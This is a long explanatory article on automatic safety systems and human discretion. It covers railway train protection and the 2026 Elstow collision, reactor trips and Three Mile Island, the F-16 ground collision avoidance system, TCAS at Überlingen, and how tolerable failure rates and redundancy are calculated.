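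A fast train that starts braking only at the signal may not stop in time, so TPWS usually also checks the train's speed before the signal. It does this with two more transmitters, placed one after the other. The first starts a timer on the train that runs for about a second. If the train reaches the second transmitter before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. With the transmitters 20 m apart and a timer of exactly one second, the limit would be 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. On the assumptions in the table, a train at that speed needs 290 m to stop.

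Engineers measure that distance to the place where a collision could happen, which is often some way past the signal. TPWS may therefore let a train pass the red signal and still prevent an accident. But a driver could pass the speed check slowly enough to avoid triggering the brakes and then accelerate towards the red signal, and TPWS would not intervene until the train reached it. TPWS also gives no protection at signals where it isn't fitted.

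### Supervising the whole approach

The European Train Control System (ETCS) continuously checks the train's speed against the braking curve. The train receives its movement authority by radio or from devices on the track, and an onboard computer calculates the curve from the distance remaining, the slope and the train's braking ability. A screen shows the driver the permitted speed. If the train exceeds it, the system warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't slow down, the computer applies the brakes. ORR ranks ETCS as a higher level of risk control than TPWS.

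Drivers under ETCS can stop or drive below the speed set by the braking curve whenever they like, but they can't exceed it, even if they know their brakes are good and the rails are dry. Because designers have to allow for poorer conditions, a skilled driver may have to start slowing earlier than necessary. This adds a little time to each approach and can reduce the number of trains a line can carry.

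Positive Train Control, in the United States, also compares a train's speed and position with a calculated stopping distance. American law requires it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, and trains entering work zones or crossing wrongly set points. Many American freight trains are very long and vary greatly in weight, so the computer needs details of each train to calculate its stopping distance. If the railroad supplies the wrong weight, the calculated distance will be wrong.

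ETCS and Positive Train Control also enforce speed limits, which TPWS does only where a railway has installed it for that purpose. In his *Chief Inspector's review* for 2025/26, Britain's chief inspector of railways, Hines, calls overspeeding one of the railway's "most significant and insufficiently controlled risks".

This kind of supervision has its own weaknesses. RSSB notes that the fatal collision at Talerddig in 2024 happened in slippery conditions on a line controlled by ETCS. RAIB is examining a wrong-side failure of ETCS that occurred near Welshpool, Wales, on 15 September 2026.

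### The collision near Elstow

In the June 2026 collision near Elstow, south of Bedford, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) stopped the front train. The second train then passed signal WH154 at red.

Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026), a law firm's summary of RAIB's June update, adds that the second train had already passed two yellow signals. Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* summarises the main findings of RAIB's interim report, published on 1 October. Video from the front of the train shows that signal WH154 was correctly red. The train passed it at about 58 mph while accelerating. The driver first braked about 10 seconds before the collision, at about 76 mph, and the train hit the other at around 50 mph. Some reports in June, including Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments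 before hitting back of train*, mistakenly gave 76 mph as the speed at the signal.

RAIB has not yet explained why the train passed the signal. In June it could not say what AWS had indicated to the driver. Hutchinson (2026), in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, describes the October report as revealing a sequence of missed warnings and unrecognised alarms, but RAIB was still investigating the reasons. ORR is investigating separately under health and safety law. Blaming the accident on carelessness would be premature, especially after Purley.

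TPWS might have stopped the train. The drivers' union, Aslef, says that it was not installed there and that it would have prevented the accident. People posting in JayMac's forum thread *Two East Midlands Railway trains collide near Bedford, 19th June 2026* also say that WH154 had no TPWS, and one explains that it is an automatic signal, meaning one that changes as trains pass without a signaller setting a route. Forum posts are weak evidence and the union has an interest in the matter, so TPWS was probably absent, but this is not settled.

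RAIB's speeds allow a rough check of the union's other claim, that TPWS would have prevented the collision. Slowing from 76 to 50 mph in 10 seconds is a deceleration of nearly 1.2 m/s². A train that passed the signal at 58 mph and, after a 2-second delay, braked at that rate would stop about 340 m beyond the signal.

The stationary train was further away than that. The second train covered about 280 m in its last 10 seconds. Between passing the signal and the start of those 10 seconds, it had sped up by 18 mph. This would have taken another 240 m even at 1 m/s², which is quick for an electric train already moving at that speed. The stationary train must therefore have been more than 500 m beyond the signal, so TPWS at WH154 would very probably have prevented the collision, provided it was working and switched on.

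### How much difference protection has made

British SPADs fell after the introduction of TPWS and have since levelled off at 250 to 300 a year, according to Hyatt and Mcculloch. The total risk from SPADs fell much further, by 90% between 2001 and about 2014, according to Zhao and colleagues. The industry scores each SPAD from 0 to 28 by how close it came to causing an accident and how bad that accident could have been. Each extra point means twice the risk, so a SPAD scoring 20 carries about a thousand times the risk of one scoring 10. Of the 293 SPADs in 2013/14, only 16 scored 20 or more.

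This is roughly what you would expect from equipment that often stops a train after it has passed the signal but before it can hit anything. TPWS may not account for the whole fall, because the industry was also tackling SPADs in other ways after Ladbroke Grove.

Andrew Evans of Imperial College London found a similar pattern in European railway accidents from 1990 to 2019. SPADs caused 40% of the accidents in the 1990s and 21% in the 2010s, according to the European Transport Safety Council's summary, *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021). Evans attributes the improvement to the spread of train protection.

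The change is larger than those percentages may suggest. For every 100 accidents with other causes, there were about 67 SPAD accidents in the 1990s and about 27 in the 2010s. That is a relative fall of about 60%, and accidents with other causes were probably falling too. General improvements such as stronger management or better maintenance would tend to reduce both kinds, so they don't easily explain the relative fall. Train protection is the obvious candidate because it acts directly on SPADs. But better driver training and better-placed signals would also reduce SPADs in particular, and these totals can't separate their effects. Comparing countries that fitted protection at different times would give more convincing evidence.

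### Why it took so long

Engineers knew how to make trains brake automatically at red signals long before most main lines had the equipment. The delay was largely due to cost. Governments and railways often judge a safety measure by its cost per life saved, which is the total cost divided by the number of deaths it should prevent. If a system costs £1 billion and would prevent two deaths a year for 30 years, each life saved costs about £17 million. British transport planners value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so they would normally reject the system and look for a cheaper way to save lives, perhaps on the roads.

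The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction collision called for automatic train protection, which supervises a train's speed continuously. British Rail tried it on two routes, but in the mid-1990s the government and the industry decided against fitting it nationally because it cost too much per life saved. The company whose train passed the red signal at Ladbroke Grove had also considered and rejected it on similar grounds. TPWS was the cheaper compromise, fitted mainly at junctions, where the money would prevent the most deaths.

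Each further signal then offers less benefit for about the same cost. Past safety improvements also make new equipment harder to justify, because fewer deaths remain to be prevented. RSSB notes that Britain had no fatal train accident between 2007 and 2020. But collisions are rare and can kill many people at once, so a decade without a fatal accident is a poor guide to the risk. Cost per life saved also leaves out other benefits of a system like ETCS, such as removing the need for signals beside the track.

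Fitting ETCS is also slow because both the trains and the track need new equipment, and neither part is much use without the other. In its 2023/24 report, ORR described plans to move 18 km of the main line north of London to ETCS in 2025. But it also found that some train companies had switched off speed supervision on existing trains or bought new ones without compatible equipment, and were relying on drivers instead.

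In 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. That year, Congress ordered US railroads to install Positive Train Control by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or certain hazardous materials. The federal regulator later estimated that it would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. Congress extended the deadline but kept the requirement, and the railroads finished the work at the end of 2020.

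## Automatic action where a person would be too slow: reactors and aircraft

Train protection covers the rare occasions when a driver makes a mistake. In some machines, even a person who makes no mistake would act too late. If a nuclear reactor suddenly loses its flow of cooling water, the fuel can start to overheat within seconds. A fighter pilot who passes out in a dive may hit the ground before waking up.

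### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor makes heat from a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them fully into the core stops the reaction. Engineers call a rapid shutdown a trip or scram. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core.

The reactor protection system triggers the release of the control rods, which electromagnets hold above the core. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes the parts of one widely used American design. If a pipe leaks and the pressure of the cooling water falls, four separate sensors measure the drop, and a simple device compares each reading with a fixed limit that engineers set in advance. A reading past the limit switches relays in two duplicate sets of logic. When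 at least two of the four readings are past it, each set sends a signal to open its own circuit breaker, a large switch that carries power to the electromagnets. Either breaker alone can cut the power. The rods, typically in 40 to 60 clusters according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, then fall into the core in about two seconds.

The logic does not depend on why the pressure fell or whether an operator thinks it will recover. The rods also fall if the electricity fails, just as a dead battery turns a signal red in Robinson's track circuit. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires the system to go into a safe condition when it loses power.

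With a single sensor, one fault could either shut down a healthy reactor or prevent a shutdown that was needed. Requiring two sensors out of three to agree solves both problems, and the NRC's reason for adding a fourth is to make testing easier. In a system with three sensors, technicians test one by putting it in the tripped condition, and then a single false reading from either of the others will shut down the reactor. With four, they can disconnect the one under test and still require two of the remaining three to agree.

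Voting does not help if the fault is in the equipment that acts on the result. On 22 and 25 February 1983, both breakers at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to open after an automatic trip signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to worn relays that staff had not maintained properly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one maintenance problem defeated two devices that were supposed to back each other up.

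Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. Their switch worked because it also operated a second release mechanism in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The NRC later required Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic signal to that mechanism too. Idaho National Laboratory describes an electronic circuit at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor of a different make, that can cut the holding power independently of the breakers.

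### The first 30 minutes

After the rods drop, pumps may also have to start and valves may have to open. Designers must decide how much of this to leave to the operators, and in several countries they leave none of it to them for roughly the first half hour.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to handle fast-acting faults so that nobody needs to act for about 30 minutes, according to its 2024 guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*. The guidance quotes a similar rule from the association of western European nuclear regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the examples of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

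The rule governs what designers may assume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backup pump must be running within 50 minutes of the alarm after a fault, and that an operator takes 10 minutes to start it. The designers assume that the operator does nothing until minute 30 and finishes at minute 40, which leaves a margin of 10 minutes. If the pump had to be running by minute 35, they could not rely on the operator. They would have to make the pump start automatically, or perhaps fit a bigger tank so that the water lasts longer. If their analysis shows that operators would need 45 minutes to work out what was wrong, they have to use 45 instead of 30.

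The 30-minute rule is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make errors just after something goes wrong, when alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It accepts shorter times for simple jobs. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm only has to stop the crane, which is the right response to every fault. The rule applies only to accidents that the plant's designers planned for. When engineers estimate the overall probability of an accident, they use realistic times for operators' actions.

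Operators can still intervene during the half hour, but mainly to add protection. ONR wants them to be able to start a safety system early, or step in when one has failed. They should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is working correctly while the signal requiring it continues. A railway interlocking restricts a signaller in much the same way.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor could no longer shed heat in the usual way. Its pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the protection system dropped the rods about eight seconds after the pressure began to rise. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical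 command to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. It was rising because water was flowing towards the open valve and steam was forming elsewhere in the system. The operators thought there was too much water, and their training had stressed that they must never let the tank fill up. Within a few minutes they shut off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. Later that morning the water fell below the top of the core and about half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

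The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the staff had left the emergency cooling on. This is the best-known case for limiting operator intervention. The operators' actions made sense given their training and the indicator light. But the automatic system needed only a low pressure reading to start the pumps, while the operators needed a correct explanation of that reading, which they did not have five minutes after being surprised at four in the morning. A design that followed ONR's principle would have stopped them from cutting back the flow while the pressure was still low.

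A person also stopped the leak. After more than two hours, a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve and had another valve in the same pipe closed. No automatic system would have done this, because the designers had not prepared for this combination of faults.

Operators are needed after a shutdown partly because the fuel goes on producing heat. Radioactive material in the fuel gives off about 6% of full power just after the rods fall, and after an hour it still gives off roughly 1%. At Three Mile Island, 1% was nearly 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 40 tonnes of water an hour. Operators have to keep the fuel cool for days, find out what has broken and decide which of the remaining equipment to use. The IAEA therefore requires plants to have enough instruments for operators to diagnose the plant's condition, and controls for bringing it to a stable long-term shutdown.

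### Pulling out of a dive

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student in an F-16 fighter passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice warned the student. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. At the instructor's third call, the aircraft automatically rolled upright and pulled out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

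The warnings could not have worked in time. Pilots who pass out this way are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). At the rate the student was descending, he or she would fall 8,000 feet in about nine seconds.

The system that saved him is the US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports that such crashes account for 26% of Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

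Auto GCAS has two main parts, a monitor and a controller. The monitor continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. The controller flies the recovery. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes an open-source effort to bring the technology to other aircraft. It explains that fighters need only one manoeuvre because they climb so well. They roll until the wings are level and pull up, at about 5 g in the F-16. Slower aircraft also need the option of climbing to the left or right, so the monitor has to determine which way is clear.

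Deciding when to act is a calculation much like a train's stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft is diving at speed *v* and angle *γ*, takes time *t* to roll upright, and then curves upwards with acceleration *a*. A simplified formula for the height it loses is:

> h = vt sin γ + (v²/a)(1 − cos γ)

Suppose the aircraft is in a 45-degree dive at 200 m/s (about 390 knots), takes 1.5 seconds to roll upright, and then pulls up with an acceleration of 39 m/s². It loses about 210 m before the pull-up and 300 m during it, for a total of 510 m. At 300 m/s it loses about 990 m. The system adds a safety buffer above the ground and starts the recovery when the aircraft has just enough height left. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns full control to the pilot.

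According to a 2022 Air Force count, which The Aviationist was still citing in November 2025, the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) lists 11 F-16s and the same three F-22 incidents, and quotes the Air Force Safety Center's head of aviation safety as saying that 15 people were alive because of the system.

Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin counted only one of the F-22 cases as a save. In another case, in 2016, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help. The F-16's record is better evidence. According to the FAA VAIL Project, no F-16 with Auto GCAS had crashed in this way in more than eight years, which is unlikely to be luck given how many F-16 pilots used to die in such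 crashes.

### False alarms

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up whenever a dive looked dangerous would keep interrupting them, and they would soon switch it off. The designers therefore ranked the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions.

The low rank of preventing collisions makes sense because pilots ignore systems that raise too many false alarms. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blamed excessive false warnings for the limited success of earlier systems, because pilots learned to "tune out" the warnings or switched the equipment off. *January Plenaries*, from the US aviation standards body RTCA, describes two crashes into mountains after pilots had silenced their terrain warnings to avoid unwanted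 alerts. One, in Alaska in 2015, killed all nine people on board a sightseeing flight.

Auto GCAS avoids most false alarms by waiting to act. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines an activation as nuisance-free if the recovery uses the maximum allowable control command and the aircraft comes down to the edge of the buffer without entering it. By then, a pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already. Waiting leaves the recovery little room for error, so the predictions and the map have to be accurate.

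The ranking also determines what Auto GCAS does when its data are uncertain. If it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, meaning which way up the aircraft is and where the nose is pointing, it does nothing, because pulling "up" while upside down would fly the aircraft into the ground. An interlocking stops trains when its data are uncertain, but Auto GCAS has no equally harmless fallback.

False activations were still a concern when the US Navy tested a similar system on its older F/A-18 fighters. One squadron made 16 flights over flat desert and mountains to check for them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy now also plans to install Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

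### The pilot's override

Pilots insisted on the final say over their aircraft, so the original test team let them override the system at any time. Testing showed a problem with this. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, one of the engineers, as saying that "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction would take the aircraft below its minimum height. A half-conscious pilot leaning on the stick could therefore defeat the recovery.

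NASA, which helped develop Auto GCAS, says the finished system locks the pilot's controls during the recovery. The lock can't be total, because Lockheed Martin lists a pilot override, and the student in Arizona woke up during the recovery and pulled harder on the stick.

An override is worth keeping because the map could be wrong, or a sensor could fail in a way that the checks miss. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor reading led software to push the nose down repeatedly. In combat, climbing into a missile's path may be more dangerous than staying low. But the override should require an action that a disoriented pilot is unlikely to take by accident.

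### Two sets of orders at Überlingen

Airliners have a system called TCAS to help them avoid colliding with other aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explains that such systems warn the pilot and recommend a manoeuvre. The pilot normally still has to fly it. The TCAS units on two converging aircraft coordinate their advice by radio, so if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. Crews also take instructions from air traffic controllers, who are primarily responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

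On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the aircraft were due to collide and told the Tupolev to descend.

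Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his order to descend and the crew continued down. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, because the system did not send them to the ground. The two aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

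The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS and moved apart, or if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended below it. German investigators blamed the controller's late action and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction, but they also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict between TCAS and a controller.

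The rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, and never to manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller stops trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. A crew may still refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft, for example by making it stall.

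TCAS has priority because it gives both aircraft coordinated instructions, while a controller must speak to one crew at a time and works from radar pictures that are several seconds old. The controller may know more about other traffic nearby, but there is no time to explain it. Engineers also made a newer version of TCAS better at detecting when one aircraft moves the wrong way and reversing the instruction to the other.

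### What a false alarm costs

These systems leave people with different amounts of discretion, and the time available explains only part of the difference.

| System | Time to act | Safe state | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train protection | Seconds to about a minute | Stopped train, if following trains also stop | Delay |
| Reactor trip | Seconds | Shut down, but only with continued cooling | Lost electricity and wear on the plant |
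| Auto GCAS | A few seconds | None, but level flight gives the pilot time | Interrupted mission, possibly new danger |
| TCAS | Roughly 15 to 35 seconds | None, but the aircraft can move apart | Unnecessary climb or descent, possibly towards other traffic |

A false reactor trip is expensive but seldom dangerous. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant that stays off for a day loses $1.2 million in sales. That loss is a strong reason to trip the reactor only when multiple sensors agree, but it is a poor reason to let an operator cancel a trip.

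A false alarm from Auto GCAS can itself endanger the aircraft, which justifies both the system's long wait before acting and the pilot's ability to override it. With TCAS, an unnecessary climb can bring an airliner closer to a third aircraft, which is one argument for leaving the pilot at the controls. However, 15 seconds is little time for a surprised crew to respond correctly, and on some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre.

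## How a tolerable failure rate is set and met with redundant equipment

Equipment that takes over a safety function will eventually fail. Engineers have to decide what failure rate is acceptable and then show that their equipment fails less often than that. On railways, they start with the risk that society accepts for a passenger and derive from it a maximum failure rate for a circuit board.

### Choosing how much risk to accept

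Under British law, railways must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A railway must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. This test comes from a 1949 court judgement about a coal mine. To compare cost with risk, the industry puts a value on preventing a death, given as about £1.6 million in the International Railway Safety Council's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017). The guidance adds that uncertainty about how to make this comparison made the industry risk-averse. RSSB's *Horizon explores* reports a similar concern from the mid-2000s, that too much caution was adding unnecessary cost.

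French railways have instead asked whether a new system is at least as good overall as the existing one. Engineers can take the target from the old system's accident record, without putting a price on a life. This test is hard to apply to a system with no predecessor.

A third principle, from Germany, is minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of children aged about 5 to 15, the people least likely to die, and puts this at 2 in 10,000 a year. One technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year for any person, because people are exposed to many such systems at once. The twentieth is a convention, and children in rich countries now die less often than the principle assumes.

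Signalling engineers at Swiss Federal Railways combine these principles, according to Global Railway Review. They first check that the risk to any individual is below a limit based on minimum mortality, then apply ALARP to see whether further measures are worth their cost.

A railway can also avoid most of the calculations. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), it may follow a recognised code of practice, or compare the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe under similar conditions. It needs an explicit risk estimate only if neither method covers the hazard.

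### From a passenger to a hazard

An explicit estimate has to turn a passenger's risk into a tolerable hazard rate. This is the highest rate, usually per hour, at which engineers may allow a dangerous condition to arise. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group's *Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis for Interoperability* (2005) shows how German engineers did this for a pilot line with ETCS. They began with a tolerable risk from ETCS of 0.23 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per passenger per hour. For someone who spends 500 hours a year on trains, that is about 1 in 9 million a year. The rest is one line of arithmetic:

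> 0.23 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 13 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The engineers multiplied by 0.7 because the pilot line used only some of the system's functions, and by 0.1 to set aside a tenth of the risk for random failures and handling errors. They then split the result equally among 13 hazards, such as a train wrongly receiving permission to move. Finally, they divided by 0.01, the average passenger's chance of dying in such an accident at 200 km/h. The resulting tolerable rate for each hazard is about once in 920,000 years. At 40 km/h a passenger is much more likely to survive, so the tolerable rate is 25 times higher.

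The result is less precise than it looks, because the tenth and the equal shares are judgements and the engineers assumed that every hazard would cause an accident. They later found they could relax some requirements by up to a factor of ten, partly because they had counted the same causes under several hazards.

British engineers set very different targets for the same hazards:

| Hazard | Germany, at 200 km/h | Britain |
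|---|---|---|
| Train wrongly authorised to move | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Permission not withdrawn in time in an emergency | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Speed limit at track works not enforced | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² per hour | 10⁻⁷ per hour |

The two countries' targets in the second row differ by a factor of about 800,000, far more than any difference in how dangerous their trains were. Britain chose a looser target because it planned to keep using voice radio to stop trains in an emergency, and so relied less on ETCS, and because a stricter target would have made the data radio much more expensive. For wrongly authorised movements, Britain chose 10⁻⁹ based on what its engineers thought equipment could realistically achieve, rather than on the risk to a passenger.

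Differences like these make it hard for one country to accept equipment that another has approved, so the European Union agreed on common figures. Jovicic (2017) explains them in *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems*, written for the EU's railway agency. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people, the target is 10⁻⁷. A country normally cannot demand stricter targets before accepting equipment approved in another.

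Aviation engineers derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ more simply. The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1230*, a British rule for military aircraft, reports that technical faults historically caused about one crash per 10 million flying hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large airliner has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a crash, and dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

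### Dividing the rate among functions

Several functions can contribute to one hazard, so engineers divide the hazard's tolerable rate among them. They usually do this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the hazard back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Suppose engineers set a tolerable rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour (an invented number) for signal 1 at our junction showing green when it should be red. A fault in any one of four functions could cause this: detecting trains, detecting the position of the points, checking the conditions for the route, and switching the lamp. The four failure rates therefore add up, so the engineers might allow each function 10⁻⁹ per hour.

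If an accident needs two faults together, each part can be much less reliable than the system as a whole. A 2001 report by CENELEC, Europe's committee for electrical standards, gives the example of a level crossing. The roadside warnings as a whole may fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the lights and the barriers may each fail at 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, because drivers lose all warning only if both fail.

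Each function then receives a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that ties its tolerable failure rate to required development methods. The second column below gives the railway bands. The last column, from IEC's general safety standard, applies to equipment that is seldom needed.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, per function | Average time between failures | Probability of failure when needed |
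|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes SIL 4 as allowing one failure in 100,000 years, the strict end of the SIL 4 band. It cites the Copenhagen metro, where interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 and train door management is SIL 3.

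These times are for one copy of one function. If a country had 5,000 copies running continuously, each with a dangerous failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, it could expect one dangerous failure about every 23 years.

### Equipment that works all the time and equipment that waits

An interlocking computer is in continuous use. If it wrongly turns a signal green, a train may arrive within minutes, so the important figure is the hourly rate at which such failures begin.

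The breakers that shut down a reactor may sit unused for months or years. A broken one does no harm until it is needed, but the fault may go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers therefore want to know the probability that a breaker will be broken when it is needed, which they call the probability of failure on demand.

The IEC puts the boundary at about one demand a year. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, finds this boundary poorly justified because the same basic formulas produce both figures. The difference still matters for testing, because more frequent tests reduce the time that a device that waits for a demand can spend broken, but barely change how often dangerous failures begin in a single device in continuous use.

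### One channel, two channels and a shared weakness

Suppose a protective device develops dangerous, undetected faults at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once every 114 years. Technicians test it fully once a year, so the time T between tests is 8,760 hours.

Just after a test, the device is certainly working. The chance that it has broken grows steadily to λT, or 0.0088, just before the next test. A demand can come at any time in the year, so the average matters, and this is half the final value:

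> λT/2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 230

That is good enough for SIL 2. Now suppose there are two such devices and either can do the job alone. If they fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time *t* after the test is (λt)², and its average over the year is:

> (λT)²/3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 39,000

Squaring the average for one device would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because the chance of being broken is highest for both devices at the same time, late in the year.

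The pair now seems good enough for SIL 4, using two devices that are only SIL 2 by themselves. But suppose 5% of the failures are common-cause failures that disable both devices at once. A flood, a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake twice could do this. For those failures the pair is no better than a single device:

> 0.05 × λT/2 + (0.95 × λT)²/3 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 4,100

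This is nine times the figure for independent devices, and the pair drops to SIL 3. The 5% of failures that the devices share account for about 90% of the remaining probability of failure.

SINTEF considers it unrealistic to assume that common-cause failures always disable all three devices, because some shared events would disable only two. Under that assumption, a third device would hardly help. SINTEF therefore multiplies the common-cause part of the probability of failure on demand by a correction factor. It suggests a factor of 0.3 when any one of three devices is enough, and 2.4 when two of the three must work. The table shows the resulting probability for each arrangement.

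| Arrangement | All failures independent | 5% disable every device | 5%, with SINTEF's factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 1 in 230 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 230 |
| Two, either is enough | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Three, any one is enough | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Three, two must work | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 1,700 |

Even with the more generous factor, the third device gives only a small part of the improvement calculated for independent failures. Beyond two devices, reliability depends much more on how independent the devices are than on how many there are. If the tests can find the shared faults, testing the original pair every month would do more than adding a third device, and would bring the figure to about 1 in 54,000.

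Jovicic calculates how reliable a detector must be if it warns a train driver of an overheating axle bearing, which can derail a train. He assumes that a bearing overheats once in 100,000 hours and sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour on overheating without a warning. A single detector, tested every 300 hours, must then fail less often than about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With two detectors, each can fail 100 times as often and still meet the limit.

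That large benefit depends almost entirely on the detectors failing independently. If 5% of the failures disabled both detectors, bearings would overheat without warning at about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit. Jovicic therefore requires the two temperature sensors to use different technology, or to come from different suppliers or manufacturing batches. Using different batches protects against a manufacturing defect but not against a mistake in the sensor's design.

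The two breakers at Salem had a similar weakness, because the same poor maintenance disabled both. CENELEC's report distinguishes physical independence, in which two items share no random failures, from functional independence, in which they share no failures of any kind. Two identical computers in separate rooms may be physically independent, but they are not functionally independent if they run the same program.

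### Computers that check each other

Modern interlockings often use a two-out-of-two arrangement, in which two computers do the same calculation and both must agree before a signal can show green. They vote on whether to let a train move, unlike the reactor sensors in the previous section, which voted on whether to act. Because either computer can keep the signal red by disagreeing, this is what the table calls a pair in which either is enough.

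The computers compare their results many times a minute. If the results differ, the comparison doesn't show which computer is wrong, so the system shuts down and the signals turn red. CENELEC divides the dangerous period into the time to detect a fault and the time to force the equipment into a safe state.

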